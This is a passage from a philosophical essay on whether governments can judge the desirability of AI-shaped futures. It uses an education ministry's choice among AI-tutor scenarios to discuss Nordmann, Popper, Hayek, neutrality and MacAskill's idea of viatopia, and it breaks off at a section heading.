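Nordmann avoids the problem by changing the wording. In the essay on responsible innovation, he suggests we say only that somebody has imagined a different world, not that an imagined future is a different world. Nobody then has to work out how history would have changed its inhabitants. We can ask whether its arrangements would be good for people like us, much as tourists consider another country's way of life and decide what they would like to take home. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, he says that we can judge whether such a world is desirable without assessing how likely it is, and that we can even ask whether it should motivate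 research funding today.

So Nordmann would have people judge whether a future is desirable, but not whether it is plausible. He would let the ministry describe the schools in X and ask parents whether they would want them. He would object to the date 2036, and to any suggestion that these schools are coming and parents should prepare for them. He thinks that people who accept a scenario as a possible future can only expect it, prepare for it or try to prevent it, whereas people who treat it as a proposal are free to want something else.

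This idea is attractive and would improve many official documents. However, a funder cannot learn from a thought experiment whether money would bring the imagined world any closer. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School takes a stricter position than Nordmann, arguing that examples of idealised technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. That seems too strict for broad aims. If a thought experiment convinces the ministry that struggling pupils need more of their teachers' time, the ministry can look for feasible ways to provide it. The restriction makes more sense for a contract with a particular supplier, where the details of the product matter.

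The new wording also leaves part of the paternalism problem in place. Officials who remove the word "future" from the document claim to know less, but if the ministry acts on its judgement of X, real children will still grow up with the results.

### Replies in defence of anticipation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. Roache thinks ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, even if it is unlikely. On this view, a one-in-a-hundred chance of harm to a million people deserves more attention than certain harm to a thousand, because the expected number of victims is ten times as high.

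Nordmann does not accept this kind of multiplication when deciding what to take seriously. It is conceivable that an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. He calls the idea simply implausible and thinks the size of the disaster does not make it worth discussing. He wants a scenario to be shown to be plausible before anyone weighs its consequences, whereas Roache is ready to weigh the consequences of unlikely scenarios too.

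Some test of this kind is necessary because otherwise anyone could take over the ministry's agenda by inventing a large enough catastrophe. But Nordmann relies heavily on precedent, which new technologies tend to lack. Hopster's test is better suited because a well-understood mechanism can take the place of a precedent.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as speculation. Roache counts thought experiments as speculative ethics, but Nordmann does not, because people who use them know that the premise is untrue. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* cites a list of six forms of speculative reasoning, including counterexamples and arguments by analogy, which hardly any ethicist would give up. Brey (2012), writing on how to do ethics for emerging technologies, concedes that reflection on future consequences may be "wholly speculative" at the stage of basic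 research.

Urueña offers the most systematic reply, distinguishing four ways in which people use scenarios and asking how far Nordmann's criticisms apply to each.

| Mode of anticipation | How people use the scenario | Example at the ministry | How far the criticisms apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | As a forecast of what is likely | Estimating how many teachers will have posts in 2036 | Fully |
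| Strategic | As a target to reach or avoid | Backcasting from Y | Largely, if officials treat the target as fixed |
| Exploratory | As one of several alternatives that widen the discussion | Comparing X, Y and Z with parents | Less, if the organisers run the exercise well |
| Critical-hermeneutic | As a text to interpret, by asking who wrote it, what it assumes and whom it serves | Asking why a supplier of AI tutors promotes X | Hardly at all |

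According to Urueña, Nordmann treats all anticipation as predictive, although anticipatory governance and responsible innovation both reject that mode. Nordmann also recommends studying the visions that a technology's promoters put forward, which is critical-hermeneutic anticipation under another name. Urueña concludes that Nordmann's critique is an argument for doing anticipation better, starting with the critical-hermeneutic kind.

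This account of what the methods are for is largely convincing. It is less reassuring about how people use them, because Urueña's test is theoretical and does not examine actual exercises. A ministry can call its workshop exploratory and still leave participants believing that a particular future is inevitable. Urueña accepts that one has to look at each exercise in practice.

Urueña summarises other replies along similar lines. Boenink answers that technomoral scenarios are meant to show how easily things could turn out otherwise, provided they are carefully constructed. She also values them as training in practical wisdom, the ability to judge what is best in a particular situation. Cynthia Selin regrets that Nordmann lacks a background in futures studies, where researchers have long used scenarios for purposes other than prediction. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* suggests one such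 purpose. It describes overly narrow and unreflective decision-making as a main difficulty in governing new technologies, and a scenario can give people usually left out of these decisions something specific to debate.

### A future content with domination

Urueña examines three criticisms of anticipation: that it makes one future look inevitable, distracts people from the present, and gives them an illusion of control. The three do not include the charge of paternalism, which bears most directly on desirability.

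In one possible version of X, a single company runs every school. From the age of five, its tutors teach children to trust the company's choice of career for them, and never mention that anyone might challenge that choice. By 2060, the adults sincerely say they are happy. They are still dominated, in the sense that others control their lives without having to answer to them. If it is wrong to judge people's lives by values they do not share, officials today cannot call this future bad, or even say that Y would be better.

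That is very hard to accept, and the paternalism argument seems to go wrong here for two reasons. First, the company produced the contentment along with the schools, so the contentment is poor evidence that the schools are good. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have come to want only what they can get. Second, people usually object to paternalism because one person overrides another's choice, but the adults of 2060 have not chosen anything yet, and what they come to value will depend partly on the contract the ministry signs now.

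It also matters how people acquire their values. As chastity lost its importance, its defenders could preach, publish and vote, and the people abandoning it could hear them. The company's pupils hear only one side. When officials assess a scenario, they can ask whether its people can learn about other ways of living, and criticise and remove those in charge. These questions still rely on the present view that such freedom is worth having, but they leave future people much room to disagree with us about how to use it.

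Officials could abuse this test by claiming that manipulation caused any change they dislike, much as a moralist in 1965 might have said that advertisers and pop singers had manipulated the young. They should therefore have to point to a specific feature of the scenario, such as a ban on rival schools or a curriculum that hides the alternatives.

Nordmann's first essay, *If and Then*, already contains the charge of paternalism but leaves room for such judgements. In it, Nordmann accepts that we may have to evaluate other cultures, the past and envisioned futures while knowing that they need not share our values, because our own situation is our only starting point. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that a transformed future cannot be evaluated in advance. The earlier view is better. It allows officials to condemn domination even when the people subject to it are content, while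 recognising that they may be wrong about matters on which their grandchildren will simply disagree, which is also a reason to keep options open. The ministry could then object strongly to a company that no parent can dismiss, and much more cautiously to children preferring to talk to a machine than to a teacher.

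## The case for governing by harms and rights alone

Some people think governments should prevent harm, protect rights and deal with the problems people have now, but should not rank whole futures. For example, officials who object to a company that no parent can dismiss are defending a right, and they don't need to know which kind of school is best. Supporters of this view argue from quite different starting points, and some of their arguments conflict.

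### Neutrality about the good life

Many liberal philosophers hold that the state should be neutral between rival ideas of the good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) names Ronald Dworkin, Bruce Ackerman, Charles Larmore and John Rawls among them. *Justice and human good* quotes Dworkin, who wanted government policy to take no side on how people should live or on "what gives value to life". This principle extends religious toleration from the question of which god to worship to questions such as whether scholarship is a better way to spend a life than sport.

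Philosophers have formulated the principle in several ways. One version lets the state promote an idea of the good only if the people under its authority consent, and another only if society broadly agrees. The second would let a country where nearly everyone shares a religion promote that religion, which does not seem neutral. Under a third version, officials should not justify their actions by ideas of the good that reasonable people dispute. The ministry could then fund scenario Y on the grounds that children read better with a teacher in the room, but not on the grounds that a life among people is nobler than a life among machines.

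Larmore bases neutrality on respect for people's capacity to think and act on reasons. Anyone who wants to coerce them should therefore rely on principles that can be justified to them. Perfectionists, who think the state may promote good ways of living, reply that respecting people does not require respecting every opinion they currently hold. A ministry that explains why it thinks human company is good for children treats parents as people who can weigh reasons. Martha Nussbaum answers that some convictions are so central to people's search for meaning that the state makes them lesser citizens when it disparages those convictions. Her argument is persuasive for religion but much less so for homework software.

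A more practical reply is that neutrality about private lives differs from neutrality about shared institutions. The state can let families choose between church and fishing on Sundays, but it cannot run a school without deciding what the children do there, and many families have to use whichever school is nearby. Joseph Raz adds that strict neutrality would endanger many valued parts of a culture, because they need political support to survive. In *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, Mang counts public education and the arts among the areas where a moderate perfectionism would affect policy.

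This reply works against the view that a school should suit every way of life equally, since no timetable could. It is weaker against the version about reasons, because officials can defend most of a curriculum by citing literacy, safety and skills for work. But if pupils learn equally well with ten or thirty hours of human teaching a week, the ministry still has to choose between them, and those reasons can't settle the choice.

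The state could fund both kinds of school. Steven Wall, a perfectionist, proposes a limited neutrality that would support this. In his view, the state should treat ideals of the good equally when each has followers and reason cannot rank them. But a country usually has only one system of national examinations, which will favour some kinds of schooling over others.

### Reforms small enough to correct

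Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who wrote his main political works around the Second World War, feared what governments do when they are sure of their goals. He distinguished utopian engineering, in which they rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, from piecemeal engineering, in which they change one institution at a time, check the result and adjust.

In *Utopia and Violence* (1948), Popper explains how a benevolent plan for an ideal society can end in tyranny. Science cannot establish which ideal society is best, so people with different ideals will not always settle their dispute by argument. Those determined to build one ideal must then win over their rivals or crush them. Construction also takes a long time, and people may come to want something else before it is finished. The steps already taken may then lead away from the new goal, so the planners have a motive to suppress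 criticism as well. Popper recommends fighting concrete evils such as poverty, disease and illiteracy directly, and leaving happiness to private effort. He does not reject ideals as such, and points out that people once dismissed the suppression of crime within a state as unrealisable.

Popper included educational reform among the tasks of the piecemeal engineer in a 1940 lecture, which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduces in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. He argued that people can judge a plan for a single institution, and that if it goes wrong, the damage is limited and fairly easy to repair. He also argued that people learn more from altering one institution in the middle of ordinary life than from the large experiments that some planners thought were the only realistic kind, because they can see how it fits with other institutions. Like Collingridge's advice, his argument favours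 trying AI tutors in a few districts first.

Small steps do not guarantee a good result. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* gives the example of American health care, whose serious flaws came about through small reforms. It can also be hard to tell whether social engineering is piecemeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political works, before the outside world knew their full horrors.

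Small technological changes can also add up to one that nobody can reverse. Each district might have a good reason to replace a few teachers with AI tutors, but together these decisions could close the last training college and leave the country in scenario X, which nobody chose. MacAskill argues that piecemeal reform also needs a sense of direction.

Popper's argument works well against a minister who wants to remake society around AI, but less well against comparing X, Y and Z, which are plans for a school system rather than a whole society. Officials can prefer Y and still test it in small trials, provided they are willing to drop it.

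### What no office can know

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge a planner would need is never all in one place. Experts may be able to assemble the relevant science, but much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and the people on the spot have it. They know, for example, which machine is idle or which ship has spare room. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means ignoring the small differences that may matter most.

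Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to those people, who could learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. He saw the dispute as being over whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan for themselves, and he did not object to planning as such.

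School staff have a lot of this kind of knowledge. One teacher knows that a certain boy stops trying when anyone praises him in public. A head teacher knows that the only person who understands the school's computers is about to leave. A national report on scenario X would not mention either, though both could affect how well AI tutors work.

Defenders of "permissionless innovation" use a similar argument against early regulation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has championed the idea, says in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that innovators should not need prior approval to create. The policy paper excerpted in The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* recommends letting innovation continue and having governments deal with any problems later, unless there is a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society.

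*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies Hayek's argument to AI law. To write ideal rules for self-driving cars, lawmakers would have to understand the sensors and software, how much risk each community will accept, and how good the local roads are. Dickinson doubts that they can know such things about new technology when researchers still disagree about moderate drinking after at least a century of interest. A law against deceptive deepfakes in political advertising might protect some voters but discourage parodies that would have informed others, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws about fraud, contracts and compensation for injury, which courts can adapt to new cases.

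He also warns that officials who lack knowledge will get it from the companies they regulate. California passed its 2018 privacy act in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, and Dickinson finds that legislators relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. He concedes that the act expanded users' rights.

The knowledge argument is a good reason for a ministry not to choose one product for every classroom, but it also counts against many laws that prevent harm. One of Dickinson's examples of a law that may presume too much knowledge is New York City's requirement that employers audit hiring software for bias. Many people who want the state to protect rights would support that requirement. Others in Hayek's tradition accept more intervention. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, warn that AI can strengthen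 conspiracy networks and violent militias, and they recommend guardrails, mainly through soft law and private governance.

The argument also doesn't show that officials can avoid choosing among futures. State schools have few prices to guide them. The ministry could create some by giving parents money to spend on schooling, which would use what parents know. But if each family bought a private AI tutor only because the neighbours had one, the country could end up with an expensive competition that few families wanted. Creating this market would also mean deciding what kind of school system to have. Dickinson wants the law to preserve the conditions in which people can make discoveries for themselves, which is also a view about what makes a society desirable, though a very broad one.

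### Agreement about disasters

Popper also thought that people could agree much more easily on their society's worst evils than on what an ideal society would be. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar claim about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like cognitive abilities. Nearly all value systems condemn extinction, mass suffering and permanent disempowerment, whereas people disagree widely about what flourishing would mean. A government that wants to act on values its citizens share might therefore focus on preventing disasters.

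Popper reasoned that evils such as poverty and war already exist, and the people who suffer from them can describe them to others. This reasoning does not cover a disaster that nobody has lived through. Two citizens can agree that human extinction would be terrible and still disagree about whether AI could cause it, or how much economic growth they would give up to make it less likely.

The comparison is also uneven, because it usually sets a broad evil against a detailed ideal. Most people would agree on a broad good, such as every child learning to read, but would argue about a more specific supposed evil, such as a happy child who prefers a machine's company to other children's. Some of the difference in agreement may therefore come from the level of detail, although surveys would have to show how much.

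Even complete agreement on which disasters to avoid would give the ministry little help in choosing between X, Y and Z, since all three could avoid them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* makes the same point, describing the range of futures that are not catastrophes as "insanely vast". This is a strong objection to steering by disasters alone, but it is no reason to neglect them, and a government might sensibly deal with them first.

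### AlgorithmWatch and existing AI

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, argues in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that governments should concentrate on holding the makers and users of existing AI accountable. The paper accepts that AI poses long-term risks, but it criticises the treatment of AGI as the only important issue and two schools of thought that it associates with this view. It describes effective altruism as an evidence-based approach to doing good that relies heavily on impartial calculation, and longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

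Loi and colleagues first object to technological determinism. Many AI leaders speak as if AGI were bound to arrive, and that assumption limits every other policy choice. Loi and colleagues want governments to treat AGI as one possible outcome among others, which governments could promote or avoid. People would then ask what kinds of AI systems they want, not only how to align a superintelligence that is supposedly inevitable.

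Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. If a calculation multiplies even a 1% chance of affecting the future by a virtually infinite number of generations, the result outweighs any present concern. But the 1% is somebody's judgement, whereas people can check the odds of a coin toss by repeated trials. The researchers suspect that such calculations give more weight to disasters with short, simple causes. Violations of human rights might erode democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. They consider this route to catastrophe about as plausible as misaligned AI, but think longtermists give it far less attention.

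Finally, they argue that the focus on extinction only appears neutral. Policies against extinction seem to favour nobody because almost everyone fears it. But a method that counts whatever is easiest to quantify gives less weight to dignity and justice, and it draws attention away from trade-offs that citizens should debate. According to the paper, companies also benefit because they can fund research on distant dangers while avoiding responsibility for present ones.

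The last complaint challenges the argument from agreement. If a policy that concentrates on what everyone fears neglects what only some people suffer, then agreement does not make it neutral. That seems right, though it does not make the shared fear less reasonable.

The criticism of false precision only partly succeeds. Expert opinion is not a measured frequency, but officials who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide how much to spend on it. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that their suspicion about neglected causes needs empirical research, and they weaken it by reporting in their notes that MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among the main challenges ahead. Dismissing questions as too remote is also risky, since some of the AI questions Nordmann dismissed on those grounds in 2007 are now ordinary policy.

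The complaint about determinism supports judging desirability, because a government that can promote or avoid AGI needs some view of whether AGI is worth having. AlgorithmWatch's position is therefore closer to open judgement than its emphasis on present harms suggests.

### What counts as harm

Dickinson and AlgorithmWatch both want the law to deal with harm, but they have very different harms in mind. "Harm is still harm", Dickinson writes, thinking mainly of wrongs that courts already recognise, such as fraud and injury. Loi and colleagues are also concerned about emotional manipulation, the water that data centres use, and imbalances of power between companies and the communities they affect. They explicitly base their approach on justice and autonomy. If AI tutors replaced teachers lawfully and with full notice, there might be no wrong to correct under Dickinson's general law, while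 AlgorithmWatch might ask whether the teachers had any say.

Even serious harm does not always justify state action. Mang observes that, for most liberal neutralists, the serious harm that hard-drug addiction can do to the addict does not justify the state in discouraging it. They are making a value judgment about which harms are the state's business.

Nobody can draw up a list of harms without making value judgements. Harms are still less controversial than ideals. Almost everyone would count a broken leg or stolen savings as a harm, and officials can act on such cases without much philosophy. Loneliness, lost traditions and unequal power are harder cases. Officials who call these things harms are already judging how good a future would be, and they owe the public the same explanation as officials who make such judgements openly.

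### Choosing where the money goes

Rights and harms also leave many permitted futures unranked, as the two forms of Y showed, but governments still have to decide where to build infrastructure and which research to fund. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on rights alone. It is less serious for Popper, who counted illiteracy among the concrete evils and so could prefer AI assistants that give teachers more time with struggling pupils to assistants that drill whole classes for examinations. His principle that politics should reduce suffering rather than increase happiness, known as negative utilitarianism, can rank many options without a picture of an ideal society.

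Popper's rule is less useful when no option relieves urgent misery. A research council might have to choose between software that helps historians read damaged manuscripts and software that helps composers write for an orchestra. If the council applied the rule strictly, it would fund neither while anyone remained poor. It could leave such work to private donors or let citizens vote, but voters would still need some idea of which project is more worthwhile. A lottery would avoid that judgement, but it would give a trivial project the same chance as an excellent one.

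The reply therefore succeeds for much of public spending, but it shows only that officials must compare particular options. A ministry deciding which schools to connect to a faster network can form a view about what pupils should be able to do there in 2036, as it must, without having to judge everything else about that year.

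## The case for aiming at an intermediate society

A ministry that can't yet describe the best school system may still know what it would need to find it, such as trials it can stop and inspectors who don't depend on the supplier. William MacAskill's idea of viatopia extends this reasoning to society as a whole. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes viatopia as a goal for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build such AI, and he thinks hardly anyone has described a good society that could come after it.

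The name means "by way of this place". MacAskill compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness. They may not know where they should end up, but they can tell that they should get to higher ground and survey the land.

### Neither a blueprint nor a list of repairs

MacAskill uses "utopians" to mean people who work out an ideal end state and then aim for it. He objects that past utopias soon came to look dystopian, and that ours would probably look no better to descendants who had made more moral progress.

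The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one by one, which Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but thinks it gives people no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive at once, such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for security and cooperation. In a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that a protopian might rush ahead because death and poverty are obvious evils, while a permanent authoritarian regime is only a risk.

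The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an AI that might soon kill everyone is also a near-term problem, so a piecemeal reformer could put it at the top of the list. MacAskill answered that protopianism gives the reformer no way to judge how much more important that problem is than the others. A reader of the essay had already asked for cases in which the two approaches lead to different actions, since protopians want many of the same things. The best case MacAskill has offered is the speed of AI development, where the two sides disagree about how much weight to give a possible permanent loss against benefits people could have soon.

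### Why survival is not enough

MacAskill's reason for wanting more than safety comes from his earlier essay series, *Better Futures* (2025), some of which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. He compares making humanity more likely to survive this century with making the future better if humanity does survive.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and the future that follows would be 10% as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views.

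The argument depends on the 10% figure, which may seem pessimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and a restored natural world. They think even this society could miss most of the value it could achieve because of one mistake that few of its members notice. For example, it might treat vast numbers of digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

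They illustrate this with a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several scores between 0 and 1, which could stand for goods such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02. So a future that does very well on five counts and badly on one is nearly worthless if we multiply the scores, but fairly good if we average them. Multiplying makes sense when one good is worth little without another, as freedom might be to someone in constant pain. It makes less sense when a good keeps most of its value without the other, as excellent hospitals would in a society with dull music.

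MacAskill also concedes that it is unclear how much anyone can now do to improve the long-run future beyond helping humanity survive. He considers this the strongest argument against his view. A gain 36 times as large is not worth pursuing first if the work is a hundred times less likely to succeed. He therefore claims only that the two aims have roughly similar priority.

### Half as good as the best

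In a note to the 2026 essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so people who think a dictator's seizure of power would spoil everything that followed can count the seizure against the outcome. The best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. This leaves a one in ten thousand chance of anything better, and it keeps extremely improbable outcomes from setting the standard.

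On the scale used in *Better Futures*, the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. We find a society's expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A society needs an expected value of at least 50 to qualify.

| Society | Prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 0 | 54 | Yes |
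| B | 45 for certain | 45 | No |
| C | 60% chance of 90, 35% chance of 0, 5% chance of minus 100 | 49 | No |
| D | 55 for certain | 55 | Yes |

Society A qualifies even though it has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, while B is perfectly safe but does not qualify. C is the same as A except that five percentage points of probability have moved from 0 to minus 100, a future as bad as the best one is good, and this difference is enough to disqualify it.

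D shows that the formal definition doesn't match the informal one. MacAskill calls a future near-best only if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. D will never reach that threshold, so it is hardly "on track for a near-best future", yet it meets the formal definition. For people who reject numerical values, he suggests a different test, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. D fails this test, and A presumably does too, since few people would call a 60% probability very high. This test is closer to what most people would understand by "on track".

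The arithmetic also assumes that we can put a number on each future. Giving a future a value of 45 means judging it exactly as good as a gamble with a 45% chance of the best feasible future and a 55% chance of extinction. Someone who cannot say whether a quiet farming society would be better or worse than a crowded galaxy cannot assign such numbers. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this can be a reasonable position.

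Taking half of a value also requires a zero point. If we assigned 0 to the future now valued at minus 100, the best feasible outcome would be worth 200 and B's certain 45 would become 145, which is well over half. Extinction is a sensible zero, but it is a choice that affects which societies pass.

Finally, the probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. Officials cannot consult such an observer, and if they used their own guesses instead, an error of five percentage points could make A look like C. The definition clarifies the concept, but nobody can use it to measure a real society, so officials would have to look for signs that a society is well placed.

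### Goods for an unknown destination

MacAskill adapts the first group of signs from John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. MacAskill suggests five:

- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
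- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

A rich and peaceful dictatorship might have all of these. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help a society to steer:

- *Optionality*: a wide variety of futures remain possible.
- *Reflection*: people have the ability and the motivation to examine their values.
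- *Deliberation*: better arguments win out over time, and decision procedures help people to get what they value.
- *Stability*: nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill describes the list as provisional. David Mathers, commenting on the essay, pointed out that it did not mention concentrations of power or wealth. In the 80,000 Hours interview a month later, MacAskill put the distribution of power first among the questions an account of viatopia must address. Some people who worry about human extinction would prefer to have very few actors in charge, or even one, because each additional actor might build a biological weapon or lose control of a superintelligence. MacAskill thinks that any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, that people who win absolute power tend to be unusually cruel, and that they no longer have equals who would tell them they were wrong.

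*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, suggests practical ways of keeping options open, such as having major new laws and institutions expire unless legislators renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The education ministry could likewise sign a five-year contract for AI tutors that lapses unless parliament renews it, though this would be little use if the training colleges had closed in the meantime.

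MacAskill's main hope for getting from a well-placed society to a near-best future is compromise. Perhaps only a minority will ever care strongly about achieving the best outcome, but its members could trade with everyone else. People who wanted as many happy lives as possible might settle distant star systems, while those who cared most about the Earth's wildlife looked after the Earth. Both groups could then get almost everything they wanted. His greatest worry about such a system is extortion, since a group could threaten to do something others hate unless they met its demands.

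One commenter on the essay suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might be a route to viatopia. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that, in economic theory, even a perfectly working market guarantees only that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, which can be true while billions of people live in poverty. The commenter agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

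### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill earlier promoted the long reflection, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity would work out what is truly valuable before taking irreversible steps such as spreading to the stars. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, by Stocker, quotes a suggestion from the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, that this period might last tens of thousands of years. Ord has written of centuries or more, and MacAskill once spoke of perhaps a million years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, and thinks that with superintelligent help it might not take long.

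The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). According to the extracts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war and pandemics. People would also grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

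One reply in the same discussion is that even this would be better than AI destroying humanity. That may be so, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that a period meant to prevent a premature permanent choice could itself become one. Hanson's objection is weaker against viatopia, which does not require society to stand still. But it does show that optionality cannot mean preserving every option, because ordinary life closes some every year.

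### Many utopias at once

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a different solution, a framework within which people could pursue many utopias. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) explains the thought experiment behind it. You can imagine any world into existence, with any inhabitants, but they can just as easily leave and create worlds of their own, so a tyrant's world would soon be empty. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another workable one that they would rather live in.

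According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick also thought that people and their relationships are so complex that planners would be unlikely to find the one ideal pattern for society, even if it existed. He therefore wanted a framework that would protect everyone's rights and let people join any community that would accept them. MacAskill notes that one could read this as a proposal for viatopia. He has described a similar world, in which people's free choices would let the best societies prevail over time.

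In the real world, leaving is hard. If a family would lose a job and half its savings by moving to another district, the local school can get much worse before the family goes. Young children can't leave by themselves, and the pupils of a company that hid all the alternatives wouldn't know there was anywhere to go. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises two further problems. Some authority has to enforce the right to leave, and nobody can leave that authority. The authority might even need to control what kinds of digital minds people create, because someone could design minds that never wanted to leave.

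The communities that grow fastest may not be the best ones either. A community could expand because it recruits aggressively or has more children. Exit rights protect people against many kinds of abuse, but they are a poor test of which society is better.

### Destinations, generators and the missing middle

The mapping essay, which appeared in 2026, sorts hopes for the world after AGI into five overlapping clusters.

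| Cluster | Central idea | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | AI creates so much wealth that cooperation pays better than conflict | People still compete for status, and might fight for position before the wealth arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and their members may leave | Someone must be strong enough to enforce the right to leave |
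| Waypoint futures | Society keeps its options open while it learns more, as in viatopia and the long reflection | Becoming safe may itself require irreversible decisions |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe in a deal with more powerful AI | Humanity may have nothing to bargain with |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer | People cannot easily check the answer |

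The essay also distinguishes destinations from generators. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it succeeds only if a particular settlement comes about. Liberal pluralism and viatopia are generators because they specify conditions likely to produce good futures without specifying the futures themselves. For the education ministry, scenario Y is a destination with a set date. A rule that every district must offer two kinds of school, publish the results and let parents switch would be a generator.

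Generators suit people who doubt their own judgement, but they still involve some permanent commitments. To prevent anyone from ever imposing a single set of values, a society might have to make the rule against doing so almost impossible to repeal. The essay suggests a constitution as a model, which people can amend, but only with difficulty.

Its most useful finding for governments is that most positive visions don't explain the transition. They describe a stable world but skip the years when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished, and power can be seized. Those years may determine which future people get. Viatopia is an intermediate stage, but it has a similar gap, since someone still has to explain how to get there from the present. Expiry dates for laws and delays to claims on resources in space are partial answers.

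The essay acknowledges that the survey has a narrow base. Almost all of the visions it covers come from people working on AI safety, effective altruism or analytic philosophy, and it leaves religious and non-Western ideas for later work.

### Waiting has a price

The argument for keeping options open assumes that what people learn by waiting is worth more than what they lose by it. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies, one worth 100 and the other 20, and has no idea which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 60. Waiting ten years means a loss of 15, because people die of diseases that AI could have cured. If the government would then have an 80% chance of choosing correctly, waiting is worth 84 minus 15, or 69, and it should wait. If the delay raised that chance only to 60%, waiting would be worth 53, and it should choose now.

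Keeping one option open can also close another. *How to Make the Future Better* discusses letting one country build up a lead in AI so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment, but warns that this could leave a single, extremely powerful entity in charge and increase the risk of autocracy. Somebody has to decide which options matter most, as with the ministry's training colleges.

### The goods are not neutral

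Societal primary goods are supposed to help people whatever their aims, but *Better Futures* itself contains evidence that some of them do not. It notes that, on some conservative and religious views, technological progress could unravel traditional and virtuous ways of living. Some environmentalists would regard settling other star systems as a moral catastrophe. People with these views have reason to oppose material abundance and technological capability as goals for society as a whole, because they cannot easily keep the effects out of their own communities.

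Avoiding war and catastrophe is much less controversial, and the list would be more neutral if it stopped there. But it would then be close to the position that governments should concentrate on preventing disasters, and that position leaves most futures unranked.

The steering conditions raise a similar difficulty. Wei Dai, another commenter on the viatopia essay, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether the better ones are winning. A secular philosopher might see a decline in religious belief as progress in reflection, while a believer might see it as evidence that something had gone wrong. Officials can partly avoid this problem by judging the procedure instead of the result, as they could with the company that ran every school. They can check whether people hear opposing views and can reverse a decision. Most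 people could accept those tests despite their different beliefs, though someone who considers doubt a sin would not.

### Whether "on track" postpones the judgement

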